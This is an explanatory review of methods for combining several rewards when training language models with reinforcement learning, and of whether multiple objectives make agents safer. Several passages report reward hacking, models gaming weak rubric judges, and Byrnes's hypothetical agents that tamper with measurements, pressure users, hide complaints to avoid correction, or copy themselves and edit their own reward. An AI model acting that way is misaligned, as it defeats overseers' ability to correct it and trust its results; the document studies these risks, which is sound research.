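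The learner in POP creates its own criteria, but it does so only once, and the documents still come from outside. The original model wrote about 1,400 to 2,700 usable questions for each experiment, then trained on them in a single pass. The improved model never wrote a second set, so the experiment can't show whether its questions and standards would have kept improving along with its answers.

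## How several rewards are combined in training language models

A rubric can produce a dozen scores for one answer, but a language model has only one set of weights to adjust, so the scores have to be combined at some point. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *GDPO* that most recent projects add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total, often without checking whether GRPO is suited to multiple rewards.

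### What adding the rewards first loses

As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, GRPO calculates the advantage of an answer with total reward r as (r − mean) / sd, using the mean and standard deviation of the total rewards for answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for having the right format. If the first answer earns 0 points and the second earns 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer earns 2 points instead, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, but the advantages are still −1 and +1, so meeting both criteria counts no more than meeting one.

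GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and adds the results:

A = (r₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + (r₂ − mean₂) / sd₂

A criterion that both answers meet, or both miss, contributes 0.

| Points earned by the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across all prompts in a training batch, so updates don't grow with the number of rewards. The rescaling keeps the 2-to-1 ratio between the second row and the others.

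With two answers, adding the rewards first affects only the size of the update. With more answers, it can also hide differences between them:

| Answer | Correct | Right format | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO favours answer 1 because it is the only correct one, while two answers have the right format. If we swapped the two columns of rewards, GDPO would favour a well-formatted wrong answer over a badly formatted correct one by the same margin.

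GDPO doesn't help when two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does. The totals are equal, for example, when two answers are correct but badly formatted and a third is wrong but well formatted. One reward is then always 1 minus the other, so the normalised scores cancel and every answer has an advantage of 0.

### Where GRPO broke down

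Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.81% accuracy and used the right format 80.66% of the time, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% with GRPO. They also tried a simpler fix, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. This gives larger advantages for meeting two criteria than for meeting one, but the model never learned the format.

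In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME 2024, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

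Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy than those trained with GRPO, but all six trained models did worse on AIME than before training. The smallest model also had what Liu and colleagues call a partial training collapse under GRPO. After about 400 of the 500 steps, its correctness reward began to fall and its longest answers grew sharply. With GDPO, its correctness was still improving when training ended.

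In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) saw a worse failure when they trained a model at Apple to describe images, as training on the sum of three rewards left it with a lower score than it started with. The rewards measured whether a caption's claims were true and useful, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it was written. On a benchmark of accuracy and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after GRPO on the summed rewards, and 52.0 when they normalised each reward separately.

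Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO did slightly better on tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter model, scoring 36.27% to GDPO's 35.58%. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were trained to pick out and explain technical terms on shopping pages, accuracy and completeness collapsed late in training under both GRPO and GDPO. Separate normalisation therefore seems to fix a real problem but leave others unsolved.

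### The easy criterion comes first

In the mathematics experiments, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness dropped. A model can shorten its answers without getting better at mathematics. It can also give up a correct answer for a short one without lowering its summed reward, because a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1.

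When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward so that only correct answers could earn the length point. A wrong answer scored 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. On AIME, this raised GRPO's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and GDPO's from 53.1% to 57.7%. Only GDPO exceeded the model's 55.4% accuracy before training. GRPO with the new reward was about as accurate as GDPO with the old one, although 29.2% of its answers were too long. Some of the harm that seems to come from combining rewards into one number was therefore due to a poorly chosen reward.

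### Weights that follow what is left to learn

Rewards also differ in scale. In the tool-calling experiments, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily dominate the sum. Normalising each reward separately removes this problem but can magnify tiny differences.

Suppose a model writes four answers, of which only the first is correct. A judge scores them 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 for politeness. The politeness scores normalise to −1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0, and the correctness scores to 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the rest. Adding the two gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.32 and the incorrect second answer an advantage of 0.84, so a politeness difference that may only be noise in the judge's scores has outweighed correctness.

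SAW addresses this by weighting each reward according to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example, the coefficient is 0.037 for politeness and 1.73 for correctness, so correctness gets about 98% of the weight and the correct answer comes out well ahead. SAW recalculates the weights from scratch at every step, using the whole batch, so a reward loses weight as the model masters it.

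SAW improved both GRPO and GDPO on tool calling at two model sizes, by 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 and GDPO's from 18.80 to 19.07. The gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas a rival method that compares gradients more than doubled it. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time. In their tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off early and format took longer, so designers can't always tell in advance which criterion will be easier.

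However, a high coefficient of variation doesn't guarantee that there is something to learn. A criterion that 90% of answers meet has a coefficient of 0.33, while one that 1% meet has a coefficient of 9.95 and so gets about 30 times the weight. If the judge passed that 1% by mistake, SAW will concentrate training on noise, much as a bonus for surprise can keep a robot watching static.

### A separate gradient for each reward

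A gradient lists, for each of the network's weights, how to change it to increase some quantity. The methods above give each answer one advantage and compute one gradient from it. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate gradient for each reward, which shows whether the rewards would move the weights in different directions.

If two gradients conflict and one reward has priority, ORPG removes the part of the other gradient that opposes it. Suppose a network has two weights and correctness has priority over brevity. The gradient for correctness is (2, 0) and the gradient for brevity is (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which moves the first weight half as far as the correctness gradient alone would. ORPG changes the brevity gradient to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (2, 1). If neither reward has priority, ORPG trims both gradients. If the gradients are compatible but one is much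 longer, ORPG brings their lengths closer together so that the longer one dominates less.

Fang and colleagues tested ORPG on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It averaged 5.589 for helpfulness and 6.904 for harmlessness, compared with 5.174 and 6.435 for GDPO. The two rewards' gradients were compatible for most of training, and most of the gain came from evening out their lengths. Removing that step lowered the helpfulness score to 5.212, while removing the step that handles conflicting gradients lowered it only to 5.563.

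They also trained the model on mathematics with rewards for correctness and brevity. ORPG raised accuracy by 1.14 points over the original model, to 66.7%, and shortened answers by 19.3%. GRPO, GDPO and a third method produced much shorter answers, but their accuracy fell to about 60%. This may be weaker evidence about gradients than it seems, because ORPG compared lengths only among correct answers, much like the conditional reward that helped Liu and colleagues. That could account for much of the difference.

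Mao and colleagues also remove conflicts between gradients, in order of priority. By itself, this raised the completeness of their model's output from 59.63% to 63.62% and slightly lowered its accuracy. Limiting how far an update could move in any one direction raised completeness much more, to 90.16%. They set these limits using gradients computed with prompts that explicitly ask for completeness, accuracy or coverage. In both studies, preventing one reward from dominating helped more than removing direct conflicts.

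### Ranking answers

Another way to avoid comparing unlike quantities is to rank answers by dominance. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) train agents to give correct answers with few calls to tools such as a search engine. Answers that no other answer dominates get rank 1, those that only rank-1 answers dominate get rank 2, and so on. An answer's advantage depends mainly on its rank, and a weighted sum of its rewards adjusts it by up to half a point within that rank.

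Suppose one call is enough for a question, efficiency falls from 1 to 0.61 with two calls and to 0.37 with three, and the designer gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and efficiency 0.4:

| Attempt | Accuracy | Efficiency | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct, two calls | 1 | 0.61 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, one call | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, three calls | 0 | 0.37 | 3 | 1 |

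The two middle attempts share a rank because neither dominates the other, even though most users would much prefer the correct one. Only the weights separate them, so ranking reduces the need to choose weights but doesn't remove it. When Li and colleagues changed the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 80.0% to 71.5%.

With the first set of weights, their 1.5-billion-parameter model made an average of 0.9 tool calls on that benchmark. A model trained for accuracy alone scored 77.8% with 2.1 calls, so the objective of making fewer calls seems to have improved accuracy too. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and make it harder to tell which steps were useful. An earlier stage of their method scales up rewards when the model finds a trade-off that no earlier one dominates. Replacing the ranking with ordinary GRPO advantages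 reduced accuracy to 77.0%, so ranking accounts for about 3 percentage points.

### Mixing policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the rewards apart for longer. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. The policies share a network, and a short learned prefix selects between them. When the model writes, each policy scores every possible next token, and PRISM combines the scores:

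z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋

Here z₁ and z₂ are scores from the policies for the separate rewards, z₋ is the negative policy's score, and the α's and γ are weights.

Ignoring the negative policy, suppose the correctness policy gives two possible tokens scores of 2 and 0, and the format policy gives them 0 and 3. Equal weights of 0.5 produce totals of 1 and 1.5, which favour the second token. Weights of 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format produce 1.4 and 0.9, which favour the first. A user can therefore change the balance after training. When Liang and colleagues gave the largest weight to correctness, format or length in turn, the model did best on the one they had chosen.

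On science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 62.73 overall with PRISM and 44.96 with GDPO, the best of the other methods. Much of this gap comes from formatting. On the harder of the two benchmarks, 81.25% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with at most 27.68% for the other methods. The difference in correct answers was much smaller, at 33.04% compared with 30.80%. With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM's overall lead was only 0.6 points.

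When Liang and colleagues increased the number of rewards in tool calling from one to three, correctness clearly fell under GDPO but hardly changed under PRISM. However, PRISM needs more computation, since with three rewards, four policies must score every token.

### Keeping a bonus below the outcome

Sometimes one reward matters only as a step towards another. In the search-agent study, Huang and colleagues wanted to reward useful evidence without making it more important than the answer. In the version that adds evidence to the total, the reward was

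R = F + 0.25C

where F measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and C is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found.

The bonus can't exceed 0.25. If every answer were either right or wrong, the bonus could only break ties, because a wrong answer with all the evidence would score 0.25 and a right answer with none would score 1. More generally, a bonus can't reverse a ranking by outcome if its maximum is smaller than the smallest gap between two different outcomes. But F gives partial credit, so a completely wrong answer with all the evidence scores 0.25 and beats a slightly better one that scores 0.2 with none. Huang and colleagues checked saved runs and found that the factor of 0.25 preserved most, but not all, of the rankings by outcome.

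Multiplying a bonus by a small factor also doesn't guarantee a small update. Suppose all five attempts at a question score zero for their answers, but one finds all the evidence and earns a bonus of 0.25. GRPO normalises rewards of 0.25, 0, 0, 0 and 0 to the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the bonus affects the update as much as a correct answer would. This is useful if finding the evidence brings the agent closer to answering, but it could be harmful if the agent has an easy way to earn the bonus.

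Giving the credit to the individual search worked better in the earlier comparison, but it protects the outcome even less. Huang and colleagues add this credit after normalising the answer scores, and it can reverse the sign of a search's advantage. They found that most of its benefit came from questions where the attempts had different answer scores. Dropping the credit for questions with tied scores lowered performance by only 0.32 points, while keeping it only for those questions lowered performance by 2.27 points.

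### Where the rewards become one number

| Method | What it keeps separate | Where the rewards combine |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a sum | Nothing | Before it compares answers |
| GDPO, with or without SAW | The comparison on each reward | In each answer's advantage |
| Pareto ranking | The test of which answers dominate | In each answer's advantage |
| ORPG | The gradient for each reward | In the update to the network |
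| PRISM | Most of the training of each policy | In the choice of each token |

GRPO, GDPO and Pareto ranking all reduce an answer's rewards to one advantage before the update. ORPG computes a separate gradient for each reward, then updates the policy with a weighted sum of those gradients. Clipping limits how much each reward can change the policy in one update. Without clipping, giving each answer a weighted sum of its advantages would produce the same update. The separate gradients still help because ORPG uses them to set the weights. PRISM does the most to avoid reducing the rewards to one number, although its policies share a network and its negative policy learns from a combination of all the rewards.

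Most of these methods still train on one number per answer, which a defender of scalar reward could cite. But in GDPO that number isn't a fixed reward. In the example with four answers, GDPO preferred a correct, badly formatted answer to a wrong, well-formatted one, and swapping the columns reversed this preference. No fixed scores for the two kinds of answer could produce both rankings. The learner needs the separate rewards, or at least a score recalculated from them for every group.

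This supports Vamplew and colleagues on how to train a learner, but the designer's goal could still be a single number. A designer who cares only about a weighted sum of correctness and brevity might use GDPO or ORPG because the model learns faster or more reliably with them. The conditional length reward shows that a better-designed single reward can recover some of what a crude sum loses.

PRISM fits their argument about changing priorities more closely. Like the kitchen robot that stored cleanliness and energy use separately, it can respond to new weights without retraining. It also has the same limitation, since it can't weight a criterion that nobody trained a policy for.

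## Whether several criteria make a learning agent safer

Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as a hopeful example of one simple reward leading to general intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley found it strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser. In that thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource.

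### The case for separate objectives

Suppose a kitchen robot earns 1 point for each patch of counter it clears and nothing for keeping plates intact. It can clear 20 patches an hour by carrying the plates to a cupboard, or 50 by sweeping everything into the bin. The robot does no harm if it never discovers the second method, but a more capable robot finds it and chooses it, because losing the plates doesn't lower its reward. The better the robot gets at maximising an incomplete reward, the more it may sacrifice whatever the reward omits.

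Vamplew and colleagues give a more everyday example of software agents that trade the green energy households generate. Each agent's main goal is to keep its household comfortable and the bills low. Bluff bids and market manipulation might help it do so, but society would not accept them.

A robot that receives separate rewards for cleaning and for avoiding breakages could clean as much as possible while keeping breakages below a limit, or give avoiding breakages strict priority over cleaning. A single Markov reward cannot express some of these rules. The robot's overseers could also change the trade-off later without retraining it.

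Vamplew and colleagues also expect such agents to be easier to question. A robot could report that going left would take a few seconds longer but halve the risk of hitting someone, whereas an agent that receives only a combined number can't separate the delay from the risk. An agent could also recognise when a situation, such as a parrot getting loose in an automated factory, involves a trade-off it has never faced, and ask a person or shut down safely. In their own work on avoiding side effects, they found that a single-objective agent took much more time and effort to tune for safe behaviour than a multi-objective one on some problems.

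### What a list can still leave out

Giving an agent several objectives protects only the things those objectives cover. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot gives it objectives for cleanliness, breakages and energy use. The robot discovers that nobody gets in its way at 3 a.m., so it can clean more, break less and use less energy by working then. Because working at night is better on all three objectives, no weights or priorities among them would rule it out. The noise keeps the owner awake, but the robot has no objective for noise until the owner notices the problem and adds one.

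Vamplew and colleagues suggest specifying several reward signals independently to reduce this risk. If three designers each have a 10% chance of forgetting noise, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three forget it is 0.1%. If they all forget it for the same reason, such as testing the robot only during the day, that chance could be as high as 10%.

They also mention satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. A robot that gains nothing from cleaning an already clean counter has less reason to keep working. But a designer can get the same effect by capping a single reward, so this advantage isn't specific to having several.

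Someone also has to set the priorities. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the engineers of a self-driving car are unlikely to be experts in ethics or law, so other people should choose the trade-offs, using a clear account of the options. They acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for people to understand. They think giving it several objectives would still make it more transparent, but don't claim this would guarantee control.

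### When good care outweighs a safety violation

Even when safety is one of the criteria, the others can outweigh it when training adds up the scores. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters to care for simulated dementia patients, as a practice partner for students. A judge scored each conversation on progress on the care task (0 to 8), the caregiver's manner (0 to 8) and the patient's state at the end (0 to 4). The simulator also showed whether each reply made the patient more or less distressed and resistant. Another check flagged safety violations, such as agreeing when a patient who has already taken their pills proposes to take another.

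GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, and it treats safety as one of those rewards. Song and colleagues warn that a conversation that scores 8 on its goal but contains a safety violation could therefore get a higher total than a safe one that scores 5. Suppose ten attempts include five of each, and they are otherwise equal. The unsafe conversations get +1 for the goal and −1 for safety, and the safe ones get the reverse, so both kinds total zero. If the patient's calmness is also rewarded, and patients are slightly calmer at the end of the unsafe conversations, those conversations get the higher total.

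Song and colleagues' remedy is a veto, under which a conversation with a violation loses all credit for performance and gets an advantage of −16. The advantage of a safe conversation is the sum of five rankings, each between −1 and 1, so it can't fall below −5. Every conversation with a violation therefore ranks below every safe one. They also replaced GDPO's normalisation with these rankings, and gave each reply its own credit for changes in distress and resistance.

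They tested the models on 200 new scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge:

| Training | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO on summed rewards | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Rankings and credit for each reply, no veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Rankings, credit for each reply and the veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

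Most of the improvement in safety came from the veto. The veto alone made care slightly worse, but the other two changes more than made up for this. The comparison with GRPO is less clear, because a violation took only 5 points off GRPO's total, and a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

The veto gives safety strict priority when conversations are compared, but not when policies are. Suppose a way of replying has an advantage of 2 when it is safe and −16 when it causes a violation, which happens one time in ten. Its average advantage is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.2, so training still slightly encourages it. The veto also works only for violations that the judge detects.

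### A reward that users can adjust

According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton told them after a 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton repeated the argument that one reward may be enough for broad intelligence, but accepted that pursuing a single reward seems, on the surface, ill suited to a general-purpose AI that users can steer.

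Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measured consequences, such as exam results or heart rate, instead of an expert's judgement of an action before its effects are known. An expert may fail to recognise a good new strategy, and an agent that depends on the expert's approval then can't discover it. To let users choose the goal, they propose a neural network that selects measurements and combines them into one reward. The agent learns to maximise this reward, while feedback from the user changes how the network calculates it.

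Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness. The network scores steps and sleep from 0 to 1 and gives steps a weight of 0.7 and sleep 0.3. The agent can recommend evening walks or runs at 5 a.m.:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | First reward | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening walks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Runs at 5 a.m. | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The agent recommends the runs, and the user reports being exhausted. The network changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent switches to evening walks.

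This proposal combines several measurements, but the agent still receives one number. Silver and Sutton add that one could treat the user's feedback as the overall objective and the network's output as an intrinsic reward that serves that objective. Their concession therefore does not extend to vector rewards.

Silver and Sutton think adjustable rewards could make agents safer. If people showed concern about an agent that makes paperclips, the network could change the agent's reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and accept that adjusting rewards can't guarantee perfect alignment.

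### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who argued that brains need several reward signals, doesn't think this proposal would make an agent safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he lists ways an agent could game the measurements. A fitness agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user to give good feedback.

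He imagines the upper level choosing weights for 100 measurements. If every combination of weights rewards dangerous behaviour, the options form what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", and a better method of choosing among them doesn't help.

Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by trial and error, and expects this to work for a while longer. It fails once an agent can foresee and prevent the correction. In the fitness example, the first reward gives the runs 0.75 and the walks 0.59. An agent that judges the future by that reward loses 0.16 each day if the user's complaint reaches the network, so it has a reason to hide the complaint. An agent with a vector reward could have the same problem if its overseers might choose new weights.

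Agents also often plan using learned estimates of value, which can differ from the reward in new situations. For example, people may avoid an addictive drug even though they would find it rewarding. If an agent's estimates favour copying itself elsewhere or editing its own reward, the reward can correct those estimates only after the agent has acted, which may be too late.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton expect agents to notice when they are causing distress and change their behaviour. They also point out that physical experiments take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement. These points are reassuring about mistakes that people can see before they become serious, but less so about an agent that conceals its mistakes.

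One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes replied that companies would probably train flagrant cheating out of current language models, but that he was concerned with future agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. His examples show that being able to change the weights is not enough to make an agent safe, though they don't prove that every combination of 100 measurements is dangerous. Silver and Sutton don't specify a reward that would avoid his objections. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists and is studying human social instincts to find one.

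### Whether rubrics resist gaming

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a language model games a list of criteria. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking each criterion. Every 25 steps, three more capable models checked the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated what share of the newly credited criteria, counted by weight, all three rejected:

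| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. Its medical score on HealthBench peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended. Larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) exploited the weak judge in the same way.

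The judges made three kinds of mistakes. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but not its dose. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports further results from Mahmoud and colleagues. Under strong verification, a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. The trained model's answers became more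 complete but less concise and less accurate.

These experiments didn't include a model trained on a single overall score, so they can't show whether rubrics are easier or harder to game.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to make gaming harder. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This may stop the model from relying on a few easy criteria, but it can't add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair the rubric before training begins.

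### Sums of valid rewards and groups of judges

Training can go wrong even when every reward measures something worthwhile. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model equally for correct mathematics, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 points. Once most attempts are like this, training has few correct answers to reinforce.

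Yuan and colleagues' remedy raises the weight of any reward that is lagging behind the others, varying widely or no longer improving. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct over three sets of maths problems:

| Training | Correct | Format | Length | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

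Fixed weights gave a better mean than adaptive weights, so part of the problem is that equal weights didn't reflect how much correctness matters. But fixed weights didn't give the best mean. Another method, which adjusts weights according to recent changes in each reward, reached 80.7, with an accuracy of 51.2.

Researchers have also tried using several reward models, networks that predict how much people will like an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that such groups substantially reduce over-optimisation, in which a model's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. This held both when researchers used the reward models to train a language model and when they used them only to pick its best answer from several attempts. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or penalising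 answers on which the reward models disagree.

Suppose three reward models score an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0.2, so an answer that exploits flaws in only two of the models gains little if the designer uses the minimum. If all three models favour long answers, padding can raise all three scores, and with them both the mean and the minimum. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) suggests that weaker reward models are also easier to game, so adding one to a sum could make the total easier to game.

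Image generators have similar problems. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on one automatically checkable reward often produced images with missing or simplified backgrounds. Keeping the model close to its original version slowed the loss of background detail, but at the same level of reward the images had similar faults. The paper used several rewards to reduce the problem and compared the results using sample images.

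### People whose values differ

Separate rewards could also help an AI serve people who disagree. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. A designer can give each value, such as personal freedom or social harmony, its own objective and let each user choose the balance. Or the designer can give each person an objective and combine everyone's scores with a formula.

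Suppose three housemates share a robot. One plan gives them satisfaction scores of 9, 8 and 1, and another gives them 6, 5 and 5. The first has the higher total, 18 to 16, but it nearly ignores the third housemate. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two fairer formulas:

- **Generalised Gini.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest and give the lowest ones the most weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first plan scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.7 and the second scores 5.2.
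- **Nash welfare.** Multiply the scores and take the cube root, since there are three people. The first plan scores about 4.2 and the second about 5.3.

Both formulas choose the second plan, but exaggerated scores affect them differently. If the first housemate multiplies all their scores by ten, the Gini scores become 20.9 and 16, and the first plan wins. Both Nash scores rise by the same factor, so the second plan still wins. The choice of formula can therefore decide whose wishes prevail, and keeping rewards separate doesn't determine which formula to use. Letting people vote on policies instead would take time and bring the known problems of voting systems.

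Vamplew and colleagues also describe an agent that apologises when its user seems displeased, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to another policy it has learned. For very large models, learning a separate policy for every balance between objectives may be impractical. Developers could instead train a separate copy of the model on each objective and blend the copies' weights to suit the user.

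Most existing methods are efficient only with a few objectives, and most research has used between two and four. Covering one theory of basic human values would take ten objectives, and giving each person their own objective could take many more. Suitable data is also scarce. PRISM, a dataset that records how much each person cares about qualities such as safety and creativity, has more diverse participants than other feedback datasets, but it is entirely in English and its participants were online workers.
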